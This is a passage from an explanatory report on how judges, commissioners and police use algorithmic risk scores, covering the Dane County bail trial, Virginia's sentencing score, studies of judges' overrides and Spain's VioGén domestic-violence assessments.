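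Randomisation was particularly useful here because the county was changing much else at the same time. A new rule had cut the median wait for a first hearing from 64.5 hours to 47.7, and the county had begun sending text reminders of court dates. In a comparison of the years before and after the tool's arrival, the effects of those reforms would have looked like effects of the tool. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues list such comparisons from elsewhere in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, and the results conflict. In two, release without payment rose by 20 and 11 percentage points while missed court dates did not change. In another, missed court dates fell from 30% to 24%.

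### Counting errors without all the outcomes

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) compare three ways of deciding: the commissioner alone, the commissioner with the score, and the score alone, with its recommendation always followed. They judge every decision by what the defendant would do on a signature bond. In their main analysis, a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have committed no new offence, and a false negative is a signature bond for someone who commits one.

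Because of the selective labels problem, the records show false negatives but not false positives. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in the commissioner's error rate between the two groups, but not the full rate in either group.

Random assignment makes the groups alike, so the share of people who would commit no offence on a signature bond is the same in both, apart from chance. Call this share *H*. Each of these people received either a signature bond, in which case the records show that no offence followed, or cash bail, in which case the decision was a false positive. In each group, therefore:

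*H* = share given a signature bond with no new offence + share of false positives

If the first share is one point higher in one group, false positives must be one point lower there, whatever the value of *H*. Imai and colleagues published the counts needed for the calculation.

| Share of all cases in the group | Score withheld | Score shown | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new offence (false negative) | 22.38% (211 of 943) | 21.31% (202 of 948) | −1.07 |
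| Signature bond, no new offence | 52.39% (494 of 943) | 53.06% (503 of 948) | +0.67 |
| Cash bail, would have committed no offence (false positive) | unknown | unknown | −0.67 |

By this simple count, total errors were 1.74 percentage points lower with the score, a difference that chance could easily produce. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, so their estimates are not identical.

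Evaluating the score alone is harder because the trial had no group in which the score alone determined bail. But the researchers know what it recommended in every case. Cases where the commissioner agreed with the score don't affect the comparison, since both were right or both were wrong. Where the score recommended cash bail and the commissioner chose a signature bond, the defendant's later conduct shows which was right. In the remaining cases, the score recommended a signature bond and the commissioner demanded cash, so the researchers can't observe how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond.

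Among the 943 cases without a printout, the commissioner was more lenient than the recommendation in 195 and harsher in 89. Suppose that 130 of the 195 defendants committed no new offence. Following the score would have created 130 false positives. It would also have removed between 0 and 89 of the commissioner's false positives, depending on how the 89 defendants would have behaved under a more lenient decision. The score alone would then have produced between 41 and 130 more false positives than the commissioner. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges by using outcomes from both arms of the trial.

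The method depends on these assumptions:

- Assignment is random, and every case could have ended up in either group.
- The score affects a defendant's later conduct only through the bail decision.
- Showing the score in one case does not affect decisions in other cases.

It does not require researchers to know everything the commissioner knew, which is its main advantage over most studies of bail records.

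The odd-and-even rule satisfies the assumption about assignment, but the assumption about conduct is less secure. Commissioners usually mentioned the score in front of the defendant, though this probably changed few people's behaviour. Supervision is a more serious concern. When the county's pretrial office supervised a released defendant, it normally used the tool's recommended level if the case had a printout and its own judgment if not. Any effect of that difference on new offences would appear in the results as an effect of the bail decision.

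### How much agreement the score caused

The commissioner's decisions often matched the recommendation even when he had not seen it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the counts.

| Recommendation | Decision | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
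| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| **Cases in agreement** | | **659 of 943 (69.9%)** | **716 of 948 (75.5%)** |

The score therefore raised the acceptance rate by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Most of the 75.5% acceptance would have occurred without the score, because the commissioner and the tool used much of the same criminal record. The score changed about one decision in 18, but an auditor who saw only the second group might have concluded that it guided three in four.

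These figures also give an estimate of how much the commissioner relied on the tool. Without the score, he disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases. If seeing the recommendation never led him to decide against it, he followed it in 5.6 of every 30.1 cases in which he would otherwise have disagreed, or about 19%. The comparable figure for Kentucky's recommendation was about 22%. If the printout sometimes did lead him to decide against the recommendation, the true figure for Dane County is higher, because those cases offset some of those in which he followed it.

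The score did not make him harsher or more lenient overall, and each group received 705 signature bonds. But when the tool recommended a signature bond, seeing the recommendation raised the share of defendants who received one from 85% to 89%. When it recommended cash bail, seeing the recommendation raised the share who had to pay from 43% to 52%.

The shifts were larger for defendants at the top of the scale. In the interim report, which covers 2,262 hearings, 36% of people with the highest score for missing court received signature bonds without the printout, compared with 17% with it. In the final report, the share fell from 58% to 45% among people with a score of 5 for new offences, and most of the lost signature bonds were replaced by cash bail of $500 or less. A small average effect can therefore hide a considerable effect on decisions about the defendants most likely to stay in jail.

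### Errors with the score and by the score alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in total errors, false positives or false negatives when the commissioner had the score. The same was true when they analysed men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants separately. They describe the estimates as relatively precise, but by their own calculations a trial of 2,000 cases would have an 82% chance of detecting a change of 10 percentage points in the error rate and only a 30% chance of detecting a change of 5.

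The score alone did worse than the commissioner. It recommended cash bail in 36% of the 1,891 cases, while he required it in 25%. Always following the score would have produced substantially more false positives as a share of all cases, with no significant difference in false negatives. A county that considers unnecessary cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a new offence by a released defendant should prefer the commissioner's judgment. If it gives unnecessary bail less weight, the data do not show which is better. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the score was clearly better.

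They also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model that newer models have long surpassed, and asked it to decide. It was also harsher than the commissioner and produced more false positives.

The final report covers all 30 months of cases, with a two-year follow-up. Danser and colleagues found new offences in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. They found no significant differences in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness either. Their best guess is that the score did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County and that bail deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail.

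Ben-Michael and colleagues count a signature bond as an error whenever a new offence follows, but if bail deters as few people as that estimate suggests, cash bail would not have prevented most of those offences. Their method does not consider what the defendant would do under each kind of bail, though they acknowledge that the right decision may depend on it.

The county ended the randomization before it had these results. In a memo of December 20, 2019 (Clark-Bernhardt 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*), a county policy manager announced that from January 3, 2020, staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody. The county received the final report four years later.

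### The evidence against over-reliance

The trial is good evidence against the fear that judges simply do what a score recommends. The commissioner rejected the tool's recommendation in 232 of the 948 cases where he saw it, and he was more lenient than the tool in 162 of those 232. Had he always followed the tool, he would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. The result fits the modest effects and frequent overrides that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found across studies of risk tools.

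Yet an official who rarely relies on a tool may still rely on it in the wrong cases. The score changed a net total of about 53 of the 948 decisions. If it changed no others and all 53 changes were mistakes, the error rate would have risen by 5.6 percentage points, and the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise that large. It therefore doesn't settle whether the commissioner showed automation bias when he deferred to the score. The researchers also found no significant evidence that his overrides were correct.

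Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing in which the score seems to have decided the outcome. According to the criminal complaint, the defendant had thrown a woman to the floor, punched her and taken her phone when she called 911. He had also missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash, and the defence asked for a signature bond. The presiding official called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment" and order a signature bond. Using a score to break a tie is reasonable if the other evidence is balanced, but it is automation bias if the score makes a strong case for cash bail look like a close one. A trial that compares averages cannot distinguish the two.

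Another limit is that one commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. The trial therefore provides some detail about his habits but little evidence of how judges differ. This is a serious gap because the response to Kentucky's law varied widely between courts.

Hanson's account in the interim report suggests that the 5.6 points may understate the tool's influence. He looked first at the score for missing court and the record behind it, because Wisconsin law allows bail only to secure a defendant's appearance. He gave less attention to the overall recommendation, which he suspected came from a debate about community standards rather than from evidence, so how often he agreed with it is an imperfect measure of how much he relied on the printout. He also said that, with experience, he could partly guess the scores in cases without a printout. If those guesses influenced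 him, the tool affected both groups, and the difference between them shows only part of its effect.

Hanson called the tool "the best tool I have". When asked in December 2019 how he would react if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new crimes or time in jail, he replied, "I'd be astonished." An official's confidence in a tool is evidently a poor guide to how much it changes decisions or improves results.

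The setting probably also made it easier for Hanson to judge independently of the score. A lawyer on each side could point out what the score missed, and the tool was simple, with its inputs printed beside its scores. He could check many of those inputs himself and form a view of the defendant without the tool. An official who hears no opposing argument, or who cannot see why a system produced its output, has less basis for questioning it, so the Dane County result may not hold for such officials.

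## Which recommendations people follow and which they overrule

Officials keep the power to override a tool so that they can correct its mistakes. The Dane County trial, which found no significant change in errors, was too small to show whether they use that power well. Court records from Virginia and a large mid-Atlantic city cover many more judges and show which recommendations they rejected. The city's records also show whether the rejections made decisions more accurate.

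### Virginia's sentencing score

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it also set out to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, using a risk score to select them. The score went into use statewide in July 2002. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the score but systematically departed from its recommendations. It found no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration.

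The score applied to people newly convicted of a drug, theft or fraud offence who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for the offence, age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. The total was meant to predict a new felony conviction within three years. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the nine added for five or more past terms of incarceration.

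If the total fell below a cutoff chosen to pick out the lowest-risk quarter, the officer ticked a box on the judge's cover sheet labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The judge could then order diversion, which replaced jail with probation, or prison with either probation or a short jail term. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for an override, but Virginia's could reject the advice with no effort, because the tick only widened the range of sentences that complied with the guidelines, and the ordinary term stayed within it.

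An earlier discussion paper with the same title, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), gives the fullest account of how judges responded. Judges diverted 44% of the defendants recommended for diversion and 16% of the others. Much of that difference would have existed without the recommendation, because people with low scores tend to have shorter records. Among otherwise similar defendants at the cutoff, those who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

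The score's influence faded. Judges diverted 45% to 50% of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35% to 40% later. One judge dismissed the tool by comparing it to psychics, and in a statewide survey, 38% of judges said they relied primarily on their own experience.

Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the prosecution and defence often agree on the sentence in advance. The judge then approves or rejects the deal. Some apparent cases of a judge overriding the score are therefore cases where the prosecutor negotiated a sentence that differed from the score's recommendation.

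A judge who ignored the score also lost little information. Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report in the online appendix to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that the score had an AUC of 0.579, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A machine learning model they built with more data reached only 0.591. They attribute the low figures partly to the narrow group of people scored, since defendants with similar offences are hard to tell apart.

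### Who gained and who lost

Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences among defendants who had the same score, the same guideline recommendation and the same judge. If judges had used only the score and the recommendation, the remaining differences would have been close to zero. The figures below come from their appendix, converted from logarithms to approximate percentages.

| Defendant | Difference in sentence length |
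|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

Youth and unemployment raised a defendant's score, so judges were partly reversing the tool's treatment of these defendants. The scoring already favored women and married people, and judges added to that advantage. The tool did not use race, so the racial difference in judges' decisions does not correspond to any factor in the score. That difference persisted when Stevenson and Doleac controlled for the risk predicted by their own model, which included race, so differences in predicted reoffending do not explain it.

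Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that judges departed from the score because they could see dangers it missed. They built an alternative risk score from a wider set of court data, and it did not predict which defendants judges would treat differently from the recommendation. But that test can detect only recorded risk, so a judge who acted on a real warning sign in the courtroom would look the same in the data as one who acted on a whim.

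Comparing eligible and ineligible cases before and after the score was introduced gives an estimate of its overall effect. Incarceration of eligible defendants did not fall, even though the recommendation could only favour leniency. Judges evidently treated the lack of a recommendation as advice too. Sentences became about 7% shorter for the 20% of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and about 10% longer for the 20% with the highest.

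A separate Virginia score for sex offenders could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after it was introduced. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores, but their leniency towards people with low scores outweighed this. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score protected judges from blame, as the recommendation may have done in Kentucky.

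Jailing higher-risk people in place of lower-risk ones should at least have reduced reoffending, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. To explain this, they put more weight on judges' leniency towards the young than on the possibility that incarceration itself makes people more likely to offend. Age is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so a court that is reluctant to jail young people cannot obtain most of the gains predicted by simulations. Defendants just above the cutoff, who more often went to jail or prison, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years, which counts against the incarceration explanation.

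The reform still raised the probability of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Racial disparities did not detectably change statewide, but in the courts that responded most to the score, sentences for black defendants became about 17% longer relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because judges there, as elsewhere, were more likely to show leniency to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with high scores.

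### What full compliance would have done

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendation for diversion. The result depends heavily on what diversion is assumed to mean for people who would otherwise have gone to prison. The table gives percentage-point changes in the probability of incarceration.

| | All eligible defendants | Under-23s relative to older defendants | Black relative to white defendants |
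|---|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | no clear change | +4 | no clear change |
| Full compliance, no custody for anyone recommended | −19 | +12 | +3 |
| Full compliance, but 12 months in jail instead of prison | −7 | +8 | 0 |

Full compliance would therefore have achieved the reduction in incarceration that the state wanted, but judges' overrides prevented it. The overrides also protected young defendants, who would have fared even worse relative to older defendants under either version of full compliance. Both simulations changed sentences only for people recommended for diversion, so the young did worse mainly because few of them qualified. When the 2019 paper also simulated removing judges' discretion over people with high scores, the age gap in incarceration grew by 15 points.

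Whether the overrides corrected errors or added them therefore depends on what counts as an error. Most were mistakes if the goal was to empty prison beds, but someone who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance would count many of them as corrections. Bail decisions offer a clearer test because the law gives judges a narrower task.

### Scoring the overrides of bail judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a mid-Atlantic city where bail judges must by law consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, the facts behind them, and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained information the algorithm did not use, such as the details of the charges and any warning from a pretrial officer.

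*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2024) reports that, in data from October 2016 to March 2020, judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release and released 54% of those whom it recommended for detention.

A judge may override a recommendation for either of two reasons. One is a preference for releasing more or fewer people than the algorithm's designers chose to. The other is disagreement about which defendants are risky. Only the second is a test of judgment, because a lenient judge will see more misconduct simply by having more people at liberty. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

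*effect of discretion* = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 19% of those released miss court or are rearrested. That rate can be compared with the rate under a rule that releases the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. But the rule's rate can't be observed directly, because judges jailed some of those 80 and no one knows what they would have done if released. This is known as the selective labels problem.

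The city's assignment of judges to cases was unrelated to the defendant once the researchers allowed for routine scheduling. Economists call this quasi-random assignment, and it meant that every judge saw much the same mix of people. Suppose that, among defendants with the 80 lowest scores, judges who released 90% saw misconduct by 15% of those they released, while judges who released 95% saw 15.5%. Extending that trend to a release rate of 100% gives 16%. The judge in the example had a misconduct rate of 19%, which is 3 percentage points worse than the algorithm would have done.

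This estimate depends on the accuracy of the extended line, but Angelova and colleagues drew the line in several ways and reached similar results. Without quasi-random assignment, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

In the study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

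The commissioner in Dane County also did better than the score alone, but that comparison did not hold the release rate constant. A closer parallel is a hiring study, cited by Angelova and colleagues, in which managers who more often overrode algorithmic recommendations made worse hires.

Angelova and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests, and for defendants grouped by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. This counts against the objection that judges may have been pursuing some other aim, such as preventing violence while tolerating missed court dates. A motive they didn't test could still matter for some judges, but to explain the finding it would have to affect all these results in the same way.

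The study measures the harm from unnecessary overrides. A judge who accepted every recommendation, including the mistaken ones, would outperform most colleagues, which shows that these judges often relied on the algorithm too little. The study does not measure the harm from automation bias or show how many of the algorithm's wrong recommendations the judges accepted.

### What the better judges knew

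The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges, so acceptance rates could not have identified them. They also overrode it at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The two groups of judges had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience. The one notable difference in background was that the judges who beat the algorithm were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

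The better judges used information that the algorithm lacked. To show this, Angelova and colleagues trained a second model to imitate judges' release decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever they added to the recorded facts helped. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which means they would have been more accurate if they had applied their own habits consistently and ignored everything else.

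The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors that pretrial officers had noted. They also relied more on money bail, which can make release depend on a defendant's savings rather than on how dangerous the defendant is. The better judges more often attached conditions such as drug treatment or counselling. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors, including race.

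Recent cases also swayed the weaker judges, but not the better ones. After a weaker judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, that judge's release rate for defendants unconnected to the crime fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to NBER's summary.

Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive. Judges' attention to mental health was not randomly assigned, so the survey cannot prove that it caused the better decisions. Still, the comparison with the imitation models makes it hard to attribute the difference to luck or to a better reading of the score.

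### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Court records seldom show whether a judge would have treated the same advice differently if it had been about someone else. Experiments can vary the advice and the person independently. In a 2019 experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 554 lay people, recruited online, to read profiles of 25 defendants and estimate how likely each was to miss court or be rearrested. One group also saw a risk tool's estimate.

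People using the tool still predicted less accurately than the tool did alone. Those who felt more confident tended to perform worse, and participants' opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy, so they had a poor basis for deciding when to override it.

The same advice also had different effects depending on the defendant's race. When the tool's score was higher than the risk participants would otherwise have chosen, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly if the defendant was black. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to set the risk above the tool's score when the defendant was black. In a later experiment with 2,140 lay people, Green and Chen found that seeing a score could change how heavily people weighed risk against other considerations. Online volunteers have no training and face no consequences, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to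 judges.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested Dutch officials as well as members of the Dutch public. They compared automation bias with what they call selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer to machines in particular, the first group should have followed the prediction more often.

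In a first study of 605 people and a second of 904, participants were not significantly more likely to follow a prediction about a teacher's performance when it came from an algorithm rather than an expert. The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

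The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the studies did not test it directly, and selective adherence may be weaker or less common among officials than among the public.

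The null results on automation bias show only that participants gave an algorithm no more weight than a human expert. Participants could have given both too much weight, and giving the algorithm too much would still be automation bias.

Neither an acceptance rate nor an average error rate can reveal selective adherence. If an official follows 90% of high-risk flags on minority defendants and 70% of those on everyone else, and the flags are equally accurate for both groups, minority defendants benefit less from human review. Virginia's judges produced this kind of gap in real sentences by being more lenient toward high-scoring defendants who were white, though the records cannot show that stereotypes caused it.

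### How far to defer

These results give a court reasons both to encourage and to discourage overrides. Training that warns judges against trusting a score will probably produce more overrides, and in the mid-Atlantic city most judges' overrides made decisions worse. Urging judges there to follow the score would have raised accuracy on average. But it would also have discouraged overrides by the 10% who improved on the score, and weakened the only check on scores that rest on a wrong record or miss an obvious danger.

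Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits every judge, and propose learning from the most skilled judges while limiting the discretion of the least skilled. Courts would struggle to apply this, because identifying the skilled judges took several years of data and quasi-random assignment, and a judge who has lost discretion can no longer show skill in using it. They also suggest teaching every judge to consider a defendant's finances before setting money bail, which would be easier and would not require ranking judges.

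The case for deference is weaker in sentencing because preventing rearrest is only one aim of a sentence. Angelova and colleagues note that sentencing judges may pursue several aims at once, which makes their overrides hard to evaluate. Punishment also depends on blame, and courts have long considered young people less blameworthy because they are more impulsive and easier to influence. A judge who gives a lenient sentence to a 19-year-old with a high risk score may accept the prediction but reject the recommendation because of the defendant's youth.

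This reply justifies some overrides much better than others. It fits the leniency of Virginia's judges towards the young and perhaps the unemployed. It does not justify longer sentences for black defendants with the same score, or the bail judges' errors, since the law had given those judges a single aim. A court that invokes the broader purposes of punishment should therefore be able to say which purpose each kind of override serves.

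A risk score can also lead judges to confuse those purposes. Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice* describes an experiment in which judges sentenced a hypothetical defendant who was either poor or relatively affluent. Without a risk score, the probability of incarceration was 45.8% for the poor defendant and 59.5% for the affluent one. With a score, judges were more likely to incarcerate the poor defendant. The score seems to have shifted their attention from the defendant's blame to the danger the defendant might pose.

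Youth can lower blame while raising predicted risk, as the title of Stevenson and Slobogin's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* indicates. A judge needs to know that the score includes age in order to separate the two effects. A judge who takes a high score as a sign of bad character may punish a teenager more severely for being young. Yet only 29% of Virginia judges in one survey were "very familiar" with their tool, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"*.

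## Spain's risk scores for domestic violence

Police everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country use software called VioGén to assess the danger to victims of domestic violence. Officers can raise the risk level that VioGén assigns but cannot lower it, whereas American judges can depart from a risk score in either direction. The Ministry of the Interior launched the software in 2007 for cases of violence by men against current or former female partners. By January 2025, police had made more than 7.1 million assessments for over 831,500 women, according to the order that created the current version, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025).

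Errors also have different consequences here than in a bail hearing. Setting the risk level too high mainly wastes police time, because protecting a woman restricts the accused man very little. If the level is too low, she may have no protection from a man who knows where she lives.

### From questionnaire to protection

When a woman reports violence, an officer gathers information from her and other sources and fills in a form called the VPR (the Spanish initials for "police risk assessment"). The version introduced in 2019 had 35 indicators, which the officer marked as present or absent. The police manual, *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), lists indicators such as attacks on other people or animals in the past year, breaches of earlier court orders, and violence against previous partners.

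The software adds up the weights of the indicators present and converts the total into a risk level. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms, gives the cut-offs for an earlier version, 4.0. A woman with 21 points was rated low risk, and one more indicator worth 2 points would have moved her to medium. The developers gave extra weight to 13 indicators that they used to screen for homicide, including death threats, the use of weapons and the woman's belief that the man might kill her.

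The tool's developers chose the cut-offs with three aims. The lowest cut-off had to miss few women who would suffer new violence, even if it produced many false positives. Most of the serious cases had to be rated above medium. The number of women at each level also had to match the resources available to protect them, so what counted as "high risk" depended partly on police budgets.

| Level | Points in version 4.0 | Share of active cases, 2021 | Longest wait for a new assessment since 2025 |
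|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible (*no apreciado*) | up to 9.353 | 45.30% | level abolished |
| Low | up to 21.886 | 41.82% | 60 days with a court measure in force, 90 without |
| Medium | up to 34.715 | 12.02% | 30 days |
| High | up to 45.284 | 0.83% | 7 days |
| Extreme | above 45.284 | 0.02% | 72 hours |

*AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) describes the compulsory police measures for each risk level, which range from basic monitoring to intensive surveillance. Officers use a second form to reassess the woman's risk while her case stays active. In 2021, only about 14 of the 69,469 active cases were at the extreme level.

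According to Estévez Mendoza in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, the program displays the risk level once the form is complete and prompts the officer to agree or disagree. An officer who disagrees must reject the result and choose a higher level. The 2025 order permits this when the officer sees signs of danger that the indicators do not cover.

The police then send the result to the court and the prosecutor. A judge decides whether to issue a protection order, which can forbid the man to approach the woman. Two officials therefore act after VioGén produces its score, first a police officer and then the judge, who sees a risk level that the officer has already approved.

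### What the validation studies found

Juan José López-Ossorio, one of the system's developers, built version 4.0 from a sample of 3,907 women who reported violence in the autumn of 2015. He followed the women until the end of April 2016, and used 60% of the sample to set the weights and the other 40% to test them.

In published figures for version 4.0, 14.3% of women suffered new violence. The tool flagged 79% of those women (its sensitivity) and left 35% of the other women unflagged (its specificity). At those rates, in a group of 1,000 women, about 143 would suffer new violence, and the tool would flag about 113 of them and miss 30. It would also flag about 557 of the 857 women who did not suffer new violence.

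| | Later harmed | Not later harmed | Total | Share later harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 113 | 557 | 670 | 17% |
| Not flagged | 30 | 300 | 330 | 9% |
| Total | 143 | 857 | 1,000 | 14.3% |

The tool classified 413 of the 1,000 women correctly. A rule that flagged nobody would have classified 857 correctly, but it would have missed all 143 women who later suffered violence.

The result is not very informative about an individual woman, though. A flag raises her estimated risk from 14% to 17%, and the absence of one lowers it to 9%. An officer or judge who assumes that unflagged women are safe will be wrong about one in eleven of them.

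Those percentages partly reflect the protection that followed the score. If an officer rates a woman at high risk and police surveillance keeps the man away, she counts as a false positive even though the rating may have been right. Researchers cannot ethically withhold protection from a control group to find out. In *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a University of Valencia assessment that she coordinated, Martínez Garay (2025) concludes that VioGén is better at identifying low risk, which it does well, than high risk, and that protection probably prevented some attacks.

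New violence is also hard to count, because researchers learn of it mainly when a woman goes back to the police. In a poster, Martínez, García and colleagues ask whether foreign-born women suffer less repeat violence, as the records suggest, or report it less often. Among women killed after an earlier report between 2015 and 2021, they found five times as many foreign-born as Spanish-born women, apparently relative to their numbers in the population. If foreign-born women are less likely to return to the police, researchers validating the tool will count some of its misses as successes.

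In 2019 the ministry added a separate scale for the risk of homicide. In the developers' test, it flagged 84% of homicide cases and did not flag 60% of the others, with an AUC of 0.80. The developers also reported that 19% of flagged cases were homicides, which implies that homicides made up about a tenth of the sample. The real rate is far lower. Eticas counts 21 killings in the first half of 2021, against 70,723 police reports of partner violence. Even if all 21 women had gone to the police, a scale with the same error rates would have flagged about 18 of them and some 28,000 others, so only about one flag in 1,600 would have preceded a killing.

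Martínez Garay urges caution in blaming VioGén for failing to foresee homicides, because no risk tool can reliably predict such rare events. She finds the ministry's claims about repeat violence consistent with the available data, but outsiders cannot fully check them because the ministry has not published the complete data or the weights. According to Eticas, most of the validation studies are by people who helped develop VioGén or who work for the ministry or the police.

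### The 95% figure

The best-known figure about VioGén is that officers keep the risk level the software assigns in 95% of cases. Sanz Gallardo credits this figure to the Eticas audit, but Eticas took it from a 2014 doctoral thesis by Jorge Zurita Bayona at the Autonomous University of Madrid. Zurita Bayona had ties to the system's developers. Their book on it, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, lists him among its collaborators.

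The figure is at least 12 years old. It predates version 4.0, the homicide scale and the 2025 reform, and neither Eticas nor Sanz Gallardo gives a newer one. Citing Estévez Mendoza, Eticas adds that officers relied on the software more when the pandemic increased their workload, but it gives no number. At one point Eticas writes that 95% of officers left the score unchanged, but the figure refers to cases. If a few officers made most of the changes, the share of officers who never changed a score could be higher or lower than 95%.

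Acceptance of a risk level does not prove automation bias, and it is especially weak evidence in VioGén. Officers can raise a level but not lower it, so those who think it is too high are counted as accepting it, at least if this rule already applied when Zurita Bayona collected his data. Officers also supply the answers that produce the score. An officer who fears for a woman can mark a doubtful indicator as "present", get a higher level and then accept it. One who doubts her account can do the opposite. In both cases the officer has influenced the result, but no override is recorded.

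The upward-only rule also limits what overrides can achieve. Among the 1,000 women in the table, a 95% acceptance rate would mean 50 raised levels. Those changes could catch at most the 30 women whom the tool missed, cutting its errors from 587 to 557. If officers instead chose 50 of the 330 unflagged women at random, they would catch four or five of the 30 and create about 45 new false alarms. They could not remove any of the 557 existing false alarms. The rule makes sense if missing a victim is much worse than wasting a patrol, but it lets officers correct only a small share of the tool's errors.

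### Killings after a low rating

The New York Times reported in 2024 on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the police had assessed. VioGén had rated 55 of the 98 at negligible or low risk. Some later texts, including Sanz Gallardo's, give the figure as 55 of 247, but 247 is the newspaper's total for women killed since 2007 after an assessment, and the review did not cover all of them.

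Although 56% of the victims were rated below medium, the score still appears to have value. The two levels below medium contain most of the women in the system, which is why most of the killings occurred there. From 2015 to 2021, medium, high and extreme risk together accounted for between 6% and 13% of active cases, yet 43 of the 98 women killed, or 44%, had such a rating. The years may not match exactly, and ratings change during a case, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that women rated medium or above faced several times the danger of those rated lower.

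We cannot tell from the review how many of the 55 deaths an officer could have prevented by raising the risk level. That depends on what each file contained. Some files may have held nothing alarming, while in other cases the officer may have left a low rating in place despite clear evidence of danger.

### A judge who cited the rating

A lawsuit has made one file public. On 17 September 2016, Stefany González Escarramán took a hospital report of an assault to a post of the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's two national police forces, and asked for a protection order against her husband. The officers reported her risk as negligible, and a judge in Sanlúcar la Mayor, near Seville, refused the order the same day. Her husband killed her about a month later.

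The judge gave three reasons for seeing no objective risk: the spouses contradicted each other and both had reported injuries, the husband had no criminal record, and the officers had rated the risk as negligible. The prosecutor had also opposed the order.

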